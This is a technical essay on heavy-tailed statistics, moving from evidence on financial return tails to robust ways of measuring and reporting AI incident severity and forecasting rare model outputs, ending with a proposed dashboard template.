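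If returns have a power-law tail but finite variance, the shape has to change. Suppose the chance of a daily return above x is about cx^(−α), with α above 2. An extreme n-day return usually comes from one extreme day, so its chance is about ncx^(−α). The standard deviation of n-day returns grows like √n, so set x = y√n to measure extremes in those units:

nc(y√n)^(−α) = n^(1 − α/2) cy^(−α).

With α = 3 the factor is 1/√n, so a return many standard deviations from the mean is only a quarter as likely over 16 days as over one day. As n grows, the power law holds only for increasingly extreme returns, and the rest of the distribution becomes normal. For a stable law with α below 2, the spread grows like n^(1/α), so the probability of a value many times the spread does not depend on n.

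Fama did not have enough data to estimate α for longer intervals, so he compared graphs of daily and four-day returns and found them almost indistinguishable. Later researchers with more data found that the shape does change with the interval. Akgiray and Booth reported in 1988 that the estimated index rises from daily to weekly to monthly returns, according to Grabchak and Samorodnitsky's *Do Financial Returns Have Finite or Infinite Variance?* Dacorogna and colleagues (2001), quoted in the online collection *Stylized Facts*, also found that tails grow heavier as the interval shortens. They concluded that the variance is probably finite.

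In *Scaling of the distribution of fluctuations of financial market indices*, Gopikrishnan, Plerou and colleagues studied the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. They used about 1.2 million one-minute returns from 1984 to 1996 and daily returns from 1962 to 1996. The table gives some of their Hill estimates of the tail index.

| Interval | Tail index for rises | Tail index for falls |
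|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.29 ± 0.07 | 3.45 ± 0.07 |
| 1 day | 3.19 ± 0.17 | 3.33 ± 0.16 |
| 4 days | 3.58 ± 0.29 | 2.99 ± 0.32 |
| 16 days | 4.9 ± 1.1 | 3.97 ± 0.48 |
| 64 days | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 7.7 ± 2.4 |

These estimates are all above 2, which implies a finite variance. Daily returns on the main share indices of Tokyo and Hong Kong also had tail indices close to 3. In the American data, the distribution kept nearly the same shape for returns measured over periods of up to about four days, then slowly approached the normal over longer periods. Fama's four-day comparison may therefore have been too short to reveal the change.

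Gopikrishnan and colleagues also found a possible reason why earlier researchers had estimated α below 2. When they fitted a power law to small and medium returns instead of the extremes, they got an index between 1.35 and 1.8, depending on the range. A stable law fitted to all the returns mainly reflects these small and medium ones.

### Replies to the finite-variance evidence

Weron found that a stable law with α of about 1.8 can produce Hill estimates near 3, which is a good reason to distrust estimates from a few thousand daily returns. This is a weaker objection to the one-minute data. Weron's simulations gave good estimates when they used the most extreme 0.04% of observations, and in the one-minute data that share is still about 480 returns. Gopikrishnan and colleagues also extrapolated their local estimates to the most extreme returns and still found an index above 3.

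Annaert, De Ceuster and Hodgson (2005) tested the same objection on Australian shares. Fitted stable laws suggested an infinite variance, but Hill estimates of the tail index were above 2 for every share. They then simulated stable returns to see whether one stable law could produce both results. The combination in the real data fell outside the simulated range.

Two studies of the 30 shares in the German DAX index disagree. *The stable Paretian hypothesis and the frequency of large returns* examined daily returns from 1988 to 1994. Standard tests of fit gave the stable law some support, but Hill estimates contradicted it for all 30 shares. *Distributional Analysis of the Stocks Comprising the DAX 30* also used both kinds of method and did not reject the stable law. That result is weak support, because a stable law with α near 2 is hard to distinguish from other candidate distributions in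 a sample of ordinary size.

Grabchak and Samorodnitsky suggest, as a compromise, that a power law with α below 2 holds over a wide range of returns but weakens or stops at very large ones. They simulated a two-sided Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, cut off at 140 times its minimum size. Sums of 50 terms appeared to follow a stable law, but sums of 1,000 looked normal. Mandelbrot (2001) described independent stable price changes as an early stage in a succession of financial models.

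### Volatility clustering

Volatility is the typical size of price changes, whatever their direction, and it tends to persist from one day to the next. In a simple model, each return is vε, where v is a slowly changing volatility and ε is an independent normal variable. Each day's return is normal given that day's volatility, but returns pooled across calm and turbulent periods have heavy tails.

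Fama rejected explanations of this kind, but his tests covered only weekends, holidays and changes in the mean return. He conceded that enough short-lived changes in the distribution of returns could reproduce any shape.

Gopikrishnan and colleagues tested the effect of clustering by shuffling the one-minute returns. Shuffling leaves the distribution of single returns unchanged but removes any dependence between them. Sums of shuffled returns approached the normal distribution much faster than sums of returns in the original order. Dependence over time therefore produced the constant shape up to four days, which looks like evidence for a stable law.

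*Revisiting Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2023) describes further evidence from Andersen and colleagues, who divided five-minute returns on 30 Dow Jones shares by each day's measured volatility and found that the kurtosis (a measure of tail weight) was then close to that of a normal distribution. Volatility clustering probably does not explain all of the tail weight, however. Rama Cont's widely used 2001 list of market regularities includes heavy tails that remain after such corrections, though they are lighter, and gives a tail index between 2 and 5 for most return data.

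The same mechanism could make AI incidents look heavy-tailed. Suppose severity is exponential within each month, with mean 1/λ, and λ varies between months according to a gamma distribution with shape 1.5 and scale 1. Pooling a long series of months gives

P(X > x) = E[exp(−λx)] = (1 + x)^(−1.5).

The pooled data and the monthly means both have a tail index of 1.5, so their variance is infinite even though no single month has a heavy tail. An analyst with 5,000 incidents from 24 months has only 24 observations of the quantity that causes the heavy tail. A Gaussian interval computed from one month's incidents could be reliable for that month and almost useless for the next.

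### One sign and no common unit

Returns can be positive or negative, and their two tails are roughly equal. This symmetry makes the mean much easier to estimate, even if the variance is infinite, because the median equals the mean whenever the mean exists, and the sample median does not depend on the size of the most extreme values. For a symmetric stable law with α = 1.5 and scale 1, the median of 1,000 returns has a standard error of about 0.055. The error of the sample mean follows a stable law with scale 0.1 and has infinite variance.

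Harm is never negative, so its distribution is not symmetric and the median cannot replace the mean. In the running example (minimum 1, α = 1.5), the median is about half the mean, and more records do not close the gap. Symmetry also kept the Gaussian interval's coverage close to 95% in Romano and Wolf's simulations, and harm data lack it.

Log returns also add up exactly. If a price goes from 100 to 110 one day and to 99 the next, the log returns are 0.095 and −0.105. Their sum, −0.010, is the log return over both days. The aggregation test is meaningful because the daily and monthly figures measure the same thing.

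Harm has no such natural sum. One AI incident may kill two people, another may expose a million medical records, and a third may cost a bank $5 million. An analyst who wants a total has to choose weights, and these can hide a heavy tail. Suppose financial harm A follows the running example, and physical harm B follows a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index 2.5. If a unit of B counts as w units of A, then for large x

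P(A + wB > x) ≈ x^(−1.5) + w^2.5 x^(−2.5).

The tail index of the total is 1.5 for any positive w, because the first term dominates once x exceeds w^2.5. With w = 10, that threshold is a severity of 316, and about one incident in 2,800 exceeds it. With w = 100, it is 100,000, and about one in 16 million exceeds it. In that case, no realistic database would contain enough extreme incidents to show the heavier tail, and an analyst would probably conclude that the variance is finite.

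### Complete and selective records

Exchanges record prices on quiet days as well as turbulent ones. When no trade takes place in an interval, Ratliff-Crain and colleagues carry the last price forward and record a return of zero. An analyst can therefore estimate the chance of a 5% fall in a day by dividing the number of days with such a fall by the total number of days.

Incident databases have no entries for days or uses without harm, and they miss many mild incidents, so the proportion of recorded incidents that are severe changes whenever reporting changes.

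A market price is also final as soon as the trade takes place, whereas the cost of an incident can take years to emerge through investigations and lawsuits. If only half of each incident's eventual cost becomes known in the first year, the latest year's mean severity will look half as large as that of earlier years, even if actual severity has not changed. Averaging over more incidents does not reduce this bias.

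Harm data also provide far fewer usable observations. The one-day S&P estimate for rises, 3.19 ± 0.17, has a relative error of about 5%. Because the relative error of the Hill estimator is 1/√k for k independent observations, matching that precision would take about 350 loss amounts from the tail alone. In the June 2026 export of MIT's incident data, at most 332 incidents were rated above negligible for direct financial harm, and those ratings are not loss amounts. The aggregation test would need even more data. Grouping 1,500 incidents into batches of 100 gives only 15 totals, far too few to estimate a tail index.

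### When the distribution drifts

The basic stable limit theorem assumes that all incidents come from one distribution. Mandelbrot faced a milder version of this problem, since his cotton price records went back to 1816 and the distribution could have changed over that time. He conjectured that only the scale of price changes had altered, apart from possible exceptions such as the American Civil War, and noted that a mixture of periods that differ only in scale still has a power-law tail.

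The limit theorem still holds under this kind of drift. Suppose incident i has tail cᵢx^(−α), with α between 1 and 2, the average of the cᵢ settles at some value c, and the power law sets in at a similar point for every incident relative to its scale. Then the total of many independent incidents, less its expected value, still approaches a stable law with the same α. For example, suppose severities follow the running example for half of a period and are four times as large in the other half. The constants are 1 and 4^1.5 = 8, with an average of 4.5. The scatter of the total is then the same as if every severity had been 4.5^(2/3), or about 2.7, times as large as in the running example. The sample mean approaches 7.5, which is not the true mean of either half (3 and 12).

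A tail index α that changes over time causes more trouble. If 1,000 incidents from one period have α = 1.5 and 1,000 from another have α = 1.2, both with minimum 1, the second period contributes about 2.8 times as much scatter to the total. With a million incidents from each, it contributes about nine times as much. The heavier-tailed period eventually determines the limit, even if it no longer describes current systems.

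AI systems and their use change within months, so old records may describe systems that nobody uses any more. Suppose there are 50 incidents a month, with severities shaped like the running example, and mean severity rises by 3% a month. An average over the last 12 months is about 16% below the current mean because of the delay alone, and its random error has a scale of about 7% of the mean. An average over the last three months is only about 4% too low, but its random error has a scale of about 12%. Adding ten years of earlier records would not help, because those incidents are even older.

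Adjusting for use solves only part of this problem. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues cite a finding by Chakraborti and colleagues that returns become normal sooner when measured over a fixed number of trades than over a fixed time, because the trade count corrects for some of the changes in volatility. Counting incidents per million uses makes a similar correction to incident frequency, but it does not correct for changes in what AI agents can damage.

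### Shared failures and repairs

Trading removes some kinds of dependence from market returns. Fama argued that if past prices predicted future ones, skilled traders would exploit the pattern and thereby erase it. In the S&P data, the correlation between returns was indistinguishable from noise after about 20 minutes, although volatility remained correlated for months. Nobody profits by removing the correlation between AI incidents in this way.

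A defect in a widely used model can harm many customers at once. Suppose each failure hits m customers, who all lose the same amount, and the database lists every customer as a separate incident. Then n records contain only n/m independent losses. If those losses have tail index α, the scatter of the total grows like

m(n/m)^(1/α) = m^(1 − 1/α) n^(1/α).

If each loss is listed m times, the limit is still stable with the same α, but its scale is m^(1 − 1/α) times as large. With α = 1.5 and m = 8, the scale doubles. The repetition leaves the sample standard deviation almost unchanged, so an analyst who treats the n records as independent would get an interval only 1/√m times as wide as one based on the n/m independent losses, or about 35% as wide when m = 8.

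A stable limit can still hold if the dependence between incidents weakens quickly enough that distant groups of incidents are nearly independent. It fails when a single factor affects every incident. Suppose severity is VY, where Y varies independently between incidents and V is the same for all incidents in a year, reflecting the weaknesses of that year's dominant model. If V is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, the average for a year with many incidents approaches either 0.4 or 1.6 times the long-run mean. More incidents from the same year improve the estimate of that year's mean, but estimating the long-run mean requires data from many years.

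The number of customers affected per failure can also have a heavy tail. Suppose every affected customer loses 1 unit, and the number of customers per failure follows a power law with index 1.2. A database with one record per customer would show no variation in severity, even though the harm per failure has infinite variance. The analyst would have to group the records by the failure that caused them before estimating the tail index.

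Repairs make incidents dependent in another way, because a serious incident often leads the developer to fix or withdraw the product. Suppose the severity of every product's incidents follows the running example, and each developer withdraws its product after the first incident above 100. On average, the mean severity in a withdrawn product's record is about 4.8, because the record always ends with a very large loss. Records of products still in use contain no such loss and average about 2.7. The withdrawn products would therefore look much more dangerous, although the true mean is 3 for all of them. Dividing the total harm from all products by the total number of incidents avoids this bias.

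A successful repair also changes the risk of future incidents. If it removes the cause of the worst incident on record, an average that includes that incident overstates future harm. The average may instead understate future harm if attackers copy the method used in that incident before anyone repairs the flaw.

Two results hold even when incidents are not independent. The expected total harm from a given number of incidents is the sum of their expected severities, and the chance that at least one incident exceeds x is at most the sum of the separate chances. For 1,000 incidents from the running example, the chance of any severity above 10,000 is at most 0.1%, however closely the incidents are linked. Clustering lowers the chance that such a catastrophe happens at all, but when one does happen, it is more likely to affect many customers. To apply either result, an analyst still has to estimate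 the distribution of each severity from records that are dependent and partly out of date.

### Where the stable model may fit better

Market returns probably have finite variance, with a tail index near 3. Many estimates of the index for losses outside markets are below 2, including those for banks' operational losses, large cyber losses and deaths in wars. One possible reason is that financial markets have mechanisms designed to limit price fluctuations, as Grabchak and Samorodnitsky point out. Data breaches and wars have no comparable mechanisms, although the victim's assets or population set an upper limit on losses.

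If losses have a tail index below 2 over a wide enough range, and enough of them are independent, their total can be close to a stable law with β = 1, even if an upper limit on losses would eventually make the total normal. The stable model may therefore describe the sum of many losses better than it describes the market returns for which it became famous. Mandelbrot had already used such one-sided laws in his research on incomes, which led to his work on cotton.

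## Severity measures that survive heavy tails

The mean severity on an incident dashboard does not stabilize within a few thousand records, even if a stable law describes total harm well. Some other measures do, because they replace each severity with a number that cannot become very large. For example, an indicator of whether an incident cost more than $1 million is either 0 or 1, so its variance is at most 1/4 however heavy the tail. The calculations below use 1,500 incidents from the running example (minimum 1, α = 1.5, true mean 3), about as many as in MIT's June 2026 export.

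### Incidents above a threshold

An exceedance rate is the number of incidents above a stated severity per unit of time or use. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, which gives an exact 95% interval for the expected count. About 47 of the 1,500 incidents exceed a severity of 10, and a count of 47 gives an interval of 34.5 to 62.5. A count of zero gives an interval of 0 to 3.7, so one year without a catastrophe is compatible with a long-run average of three a year.

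Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, publishes exceedance rates with intervals of this kind. It compares its cars' crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
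| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The last row implies about three crashes for Waymo. The exact interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, or 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles. This interval spans a factor of 14, but all of it is far below the human benchmark. In Atlanta, the dashboard shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes. The human benchmark predicts only 1.9 such crashes over the 8.6 million miles driven there, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

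In 41% of the reported crashes for which Waymo estimates impact speeds, no vehicle's speed changed by 1 mph or more. The number of these minor crashes the company reported would heavily affect mean severity but not the rate of serious injuries. In June 2025, Waymo refocused its dashboard on the most severe outcomes because they directly measure what matters for safety (Waymo, 2025).

An exceedance rate does not show how far above the threshold the incidents were, though using several thresholds helps. The exact interval is also too narrow if one failure causes many of the recorded incidents.

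Severity ratings can be counted in the same way. *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, rejects averages of ordered ratings. Instead, Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, recommends estimating the probability of reaching a stated level k:

P(failure) × P(harm | failure) × P(level k or above | harm and failure).

If an agent fails in one session in 1,000, one failure in 20 causes harm, and one harm in 100 reaches severity level 4, then harm reaches level 4 in one session in two million. This calculation needs no assumption about the distance between levels, though Srivastava has not tested whether the framework improves decisions.

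Counts by level would also have prevented the wrong conclusion in the earlier example of two years with 1,000 incidents each. Year A had no incidents at level 4 or above, and year B had 20. If the underlying rates were equal, a split that uneven would occur about once in 500,000 comparisons. The five incidents at level 5 alone would be weaker evidence, since a split of five to zero would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

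When most incidents fall into the lowest severity levels, as 96% did in the self-driving data, their counts provide little information about serious harm. Abraham and colleagues suggest validated injury scales such as KABCO, which American police use for crashes. Waymo's category for serious injury or death consists of the scale's top two levels.

### Medians and high percentiles

The median of 1,500 severities has a standard error of only 1.7%. It describes an ordinary incident well but barely responds to the tail.

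The 99th percentile is more informative about severe incidents. In the running example it is 21.5, with a standard error of about 17%. An analyst can get a confidence interval for it without assuming a particular distribution. The number of incidents above the true 99th percentile is binomial with mean 15, and is between 8 and 23 in about 96% of samples. In those samples, the percentile lies between the 24th largest and the 8th largest severity, which are typically about 16 and 33.

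Percentiles depend on which mild incidents enter the database. If the database misses every incident below 2, the 99th percentile of recorded severity doubles to 43, although the number of incidents above 21.5 is unchanged. A percentile also doesn't measure how severe the incidents above it are. A Pareto distribution with α = 1.2 could have the same 99th percentile of 21.5, but its incidents above that level would average 129 instead of 65.

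The data soon run out further into the tail. The 99.9th percentile is 100, and on average only 1.5 of the 1,500 incidents exceed it.

### Capped means and the harm above the cap

A capped mean counts every severity above a cap M as equal to M. In the running example it equals 3 − 2/√M, so a cap of 100 gives 2.8. The capped severities have a standard deviation of 5.4, which makes the standard error 0.14, or 5% of the capped mean. The capped mean leaves out harm above the cap, which accounts for 0.2 of the true mean of 3, or about 7%.

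With α = 1.2, the capped mean is 4.0 and the harm above the cap is 2.0, a third of the true mean of 6. The capped means of the two distributions differ by only 43%, although their true means differ by 100%.

A higher cap omits less harm but makes the estimate less reliable. Raising the cap from 20 to 1,000 reduces the share of harm above it from 15% to 2% but increases the standard error from 3% to 9%. With a cap of 1,000, 95% of samples contain no incident that reaches the cap, so the Gaussian interval has much the same problem as without a cap. A cap of 100 is a compromise, though its Gaussian interval is still slightly too narrow.

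The harm above the cap needs its own estimate because it is far more uncertain. If the tail is a power law above some threshold u, its average per incident is

P(X > u) (M/u)^(−α) M/(α − 1).

The 50 largest of 1,500 severities are typically those above 9.7. Suppose they give a Hill estimate of 1.5, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 1.9. The formula gives 2.5 at α = 1.1, 0.2 at α = 1.5 and 0.04 at α = 1.9.

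Adding this remainder to the capped mean gives an estimate of the full mean based on the fitted tail. Here the estimate is 3.0, but it could range from about 2.8 to 5.3 from the uncertainty in α alone. The calculation also assumes that the same power law continues beyond the largest recorded loss, where there are no data to test it.

If the estimated α is 1 or less, the fitted mean is infinite. This is not necessarily a software error, because even a simple random variable can produce an infinite mean. Chen and Wang give the example of 1/U, where U is uniform between 0 and 1. When the fitted mean is infinite, the analyst should publish a mean only if severity has a known limit, as a shadow mean requires.

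### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the mean severity of the worst incidents, here the worst 1%. Unlike the 99th percentile, it reflects how far those incidents exceed that percentile. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times the percentile, and in the running example it is about 65. It is infinite when α is 1 or less.

Estimating expected shortfall from 1,500 incidents means averaging the 15 largest, so infinite variance is again a problem, and the sample is very small. In about 37% of samples no incident exceeds 131, and the average of the worst 15 is then only about 41. Yamai and Yoshiba (2002) found in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk* that expected shortfall needs a larger sample than a percentile to be as accurate. They also found, in the simulations in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk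 under Market Stress*, that both measures may underestimate the risk of assets with fat tails.

Insurers need enough capital to pay for extreme losses, so they have to account for the tail even if they use a more stable measure of severity. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that when tails are heavy enough, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium.

| Measure | True value, α = 1.5 | True value, α = 1.2 | Standard error at α = 1.5 |
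|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents above 10 | 47 | 95 | 15% |
| Incidents above 100 | 1.5 | 6 | 82% |
| Median | 1.59 | 1.78 | 2% |
| 99th percentile | 21.5 | 46 | 17% |
| Mean capped at 100 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5% |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 65 | 278 | infinite |
| Mean | 3 | 6 | infinite |

The number of incidents above 10 doubles when α falls to 1.2, just as the mean does, and 1,500 records are enough to detect the change.

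### Why trimming removes the wrong incidents

Statisticians often discard the most extreme observations before averaging. This is reasonable when extreme values are likely to be measurement errors, but the largest AI incidents are usually real and may account for most of the harm.

Discarding the worst 1% of incidents in the running example removes 22% of all harm and leaves a mean of 2.38. With α = 1.2, the same cut removes 46% and leaves a mean of 3.25. In the decentralised-finance data, discarding just two of the 135 incidents would remove 61% of the losses. A capped mean is a better choice because a catastrophe still raises it, but by a limited amount.

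### Robust estimators and the limit on their accuracy

Some estimators reduce the influence of extreme values while still estimating the full mean. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) uses such estimators to choose repeatedly between options with unknown average payoffs. One is a truncated mean, which discards values above a limit that rises as records accumulate, so the error from discarding them shrinks toward zero. To set the limit, the analyst needs an upper bound on E[|X|^(1+ε)] for some ε between 0 and 1, which cannot be determined from a sample.

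The median-of-means estimator divides the records into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. One huge incident can distort only one block's average. For 1,500 incidents and an error probability of 2.5% on each side, the formula used by Bubeck and colleagues gives 30 blocks of 50 incidents.

However, the average of 50 incidents is usually below the true mean, so the median of such averages is too. In the running example, this median is typically about 2.6, compared with about 2.9 for the ordinary mean of all 1,500 incidents. Median-of-means therefore prevents the occasional enormous overestimate but makes the usual underestimate worse. The proven guarantee is also very weak at this sample size. Even with the best choice of ε, it only limits the error to about 13 with 95% confidence, which is more than four times the true mean.

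The ordinary mean is the value y for which the differences X − y add up to zero. Olivier Catoni's estimator first transforms each difference with a function that grows much more slowly than the difference itself, such as ln(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x. A difference of 10,000 then has only about four times as much influence as a difference of 10. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) notes that the estimator depends on the variance and the chosen confidence level.

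Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ*, removed the need to know the variance, but the variance must still be finite. With probability at least 1 − δ, their estimator's error is at most about σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n). If severity in the running example has a maximum of 8 billion, σ is 518. For 1,500 incidents and δ = 0.05, the error bound is then about 33, or eleven times the true mean.

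No estimator can avoid slow convergence when the variance is infinite. Suppose an incident causes harm L with a small probability p and no harm otherwise. Choose p = ln(1/δ)/n, so that a sample of n incidents contains no harm with probability of about δ. An analyst with such a sample cannot distinguish this distribution from one in which harm never occurs, and an estimate of zero misses the whole mean, pL. If E[X^(1+ε)] = pL^(1+ε) has to equal a fixed number v, then

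pL = v^(1/(1+ε)) (ln(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)).

*Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) proves a lower bound of this form for every estimator, and median-of-means achieves it up to constant factors. With α = 1.5, ε can be anything below 0.5, so the exponent of n approaches 1/3. The ordinary mean converges at the same rate, so halving the error takes eight times as many records with either estimator.

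Robust estimators do help with very rare, large errors. In the running example, cutting the chance that the error exceeds its margin from 5% to 0.05% widens the ordinary mean's margin about 22-fold, but widens the guaranteed margin for median-of-means only about 1.4-fold.

If the mean is infinite, neither the truncated mean nor median-of-means is valid. *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) proposes averaging the medians of small groups instead. That average can be stable, but for one-sided harm it does not estimate the mean. With groups of three incidents from the running example, it approaches 1.93, although the mean is 3.

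### Subsampling intervals

Subsampling keeps the ordinary mean and replaces the 1.96 in the Gaussian interval. The analyst draws many subsets of b records without replacement, with b much smaller than n, and computes a t-statistic for each, treating the full sample's mean as the true mean. The distribution of these t-statistics gives the new cut-off. Romano and Wolf proved that, for α between 1 and 2, the method has correct coverage in large samples without requiring an estimate of α.

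Choosing b is difficult. If b is close to n, every subset resembles the full sample and the interval is too narrow. If b is too small, the t-statistics may not resemble those of a large sample. Romano and Wolf compute intervals for many values of b and choose one from the range where the endpoints change least.

In their simulations with 100 Pareto observations, this raised coverage from 68% to 88% at α = 1.5 and from 24% to 61% at α = 1.1, still below the intended 95% in both cases. *Subsampling the mean of heavy-tailed dependent observations* (Kokoszka and Wolf, 2002) extended the theory to some kinds of dependent data, including models of volatility clustering.

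Cornea and Davidson proposed an alternative for data whose sums approach a stable law. They estimate α and β, simulate samples from the stable law with those parameters, and take the cut-off from the simulated t-statistics. This worked better than subsampling in their simulations, and they judged its results satisfactory unless α was close to 1 and the distribution was heavily skewed. Harm is always heavily skewed, so their method is least reliable for the heaviest-tailed harm data.

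### Where averages are sound

The average score on a model test has none of these problems if the score has fixed limits. A pass rate, for example, is the mean of zeros and ones. The standard deviation of those values is at most 0.5, so 1,500 independent questions give a margin of error of at most about 2.5 percentage points.

Many tests are much smaller, though. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of results from tests of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers all 20 questions in a test correctly, that interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Wilson interval, which would be 84% to 100% here, or a Bayesian interval. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is also valid but usually wider than necessary. If several questions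 concern the same text, the analysis must allow for the dependence between them.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades the severity of language models' errors on a scale with eight positive levels. For 17 of 21 models, the frequency of errors fell more slowly with severity than it would under an exponential distribution. The study calls these distributions "heavy-tailed", but acknowledges that a bounded scale cannot support claims about an infinite tail. The mean grade, like any mean rating, does not measure the amount of harm. Neither does a pass rate, which counts a mistaken $10 refund and a deleted customer database as equal failures.

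### Forecasting rare model outputs

A test with a thousand queries may contain no dangerous output from a model that will answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme-value theory to extrapolate. They measured each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows a chosen behaviour. This can be above zero even if the model refuses nearly every time. They then converted p to a score,

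ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the fraction of queries above each score, using only the ten highest scores. Extending the line gives the highest elicitation probability to expect among many more queries.

Suppose the worst query in 100 elicits the behaviour with probability p = 0.0001, and the worst in 1,000 with p = 0.001. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. If each further tenfold increase in the number of queries also multiplies −ln p by 0.75, the worst of 100,000 queries has a probability of about 2%.

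Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Anthropic models from 2024, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They forecast the worst of up to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. With the larger samples, forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they forecast 90,000 queries from 900. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a lognormal fitted to all the queries, which supports fitting the tail separately.

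The forecasts depend on only ten queries and have no uncertainty intervals. The tests covered extrapolation by at most three orders of magnitude, on the assumption that the deployed model would receive the same kinds of queries, but attackers adapt their queries. Because the method forecasts how likely an output is and not how much harm it causes, its results could inform an exceedance rate, but a forecast of mean severity would still need loss data.

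### A reporting template

A dashboard for incidents with known losses could publish the entries below. The examples assume 1,500 incidents and 300 million uses in a year, and the brackets show 95% intervals. The range for harm above the cap reflects only the uncertainty in α.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Incidents above 10, per million uses | 0.16 (0.12 to 0.21), from 47 incidents |
| Incidents above 100, per million uses | 0.007 (0.001 to 0.024), from 2 incidents |
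| Median severity | 1.59 (1.53 to 1.64) |
| 99th percentile | 21.5 (16 to 33) |
| Mean capped at 100 | 2.80 (2.53 to 3.07) |
| Estimated harm above the cap, per incident | 0.2 (0.04 to 2.5), for α from 1.9 to 1.1 |
| Largest incidents | each listed with its loss, its source and any dispute about AI's role |
| Incidents without a loss amount | number at each severity rating |

The publisher should set the thresholds and the cap before seeing the year's data. It should also state the unit of harm, the rule for including incidents, and whether each record covers one failure or one victim. Losses often take years to emerge, so a fair comparison uses figures taken at the same point after each year ended, such as 12 months.

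These entries limit how much a disputed catastrophe can change the main figures. With each loss capped at $100 million, adding the Binance theft to MIT's 1,498 incidents would raise the mean by at most about $67,000, compared with about $4.2 million without the cap. It would also add one incident to the count above the cap. Readers would still see the full loss in the list of largest incidents.
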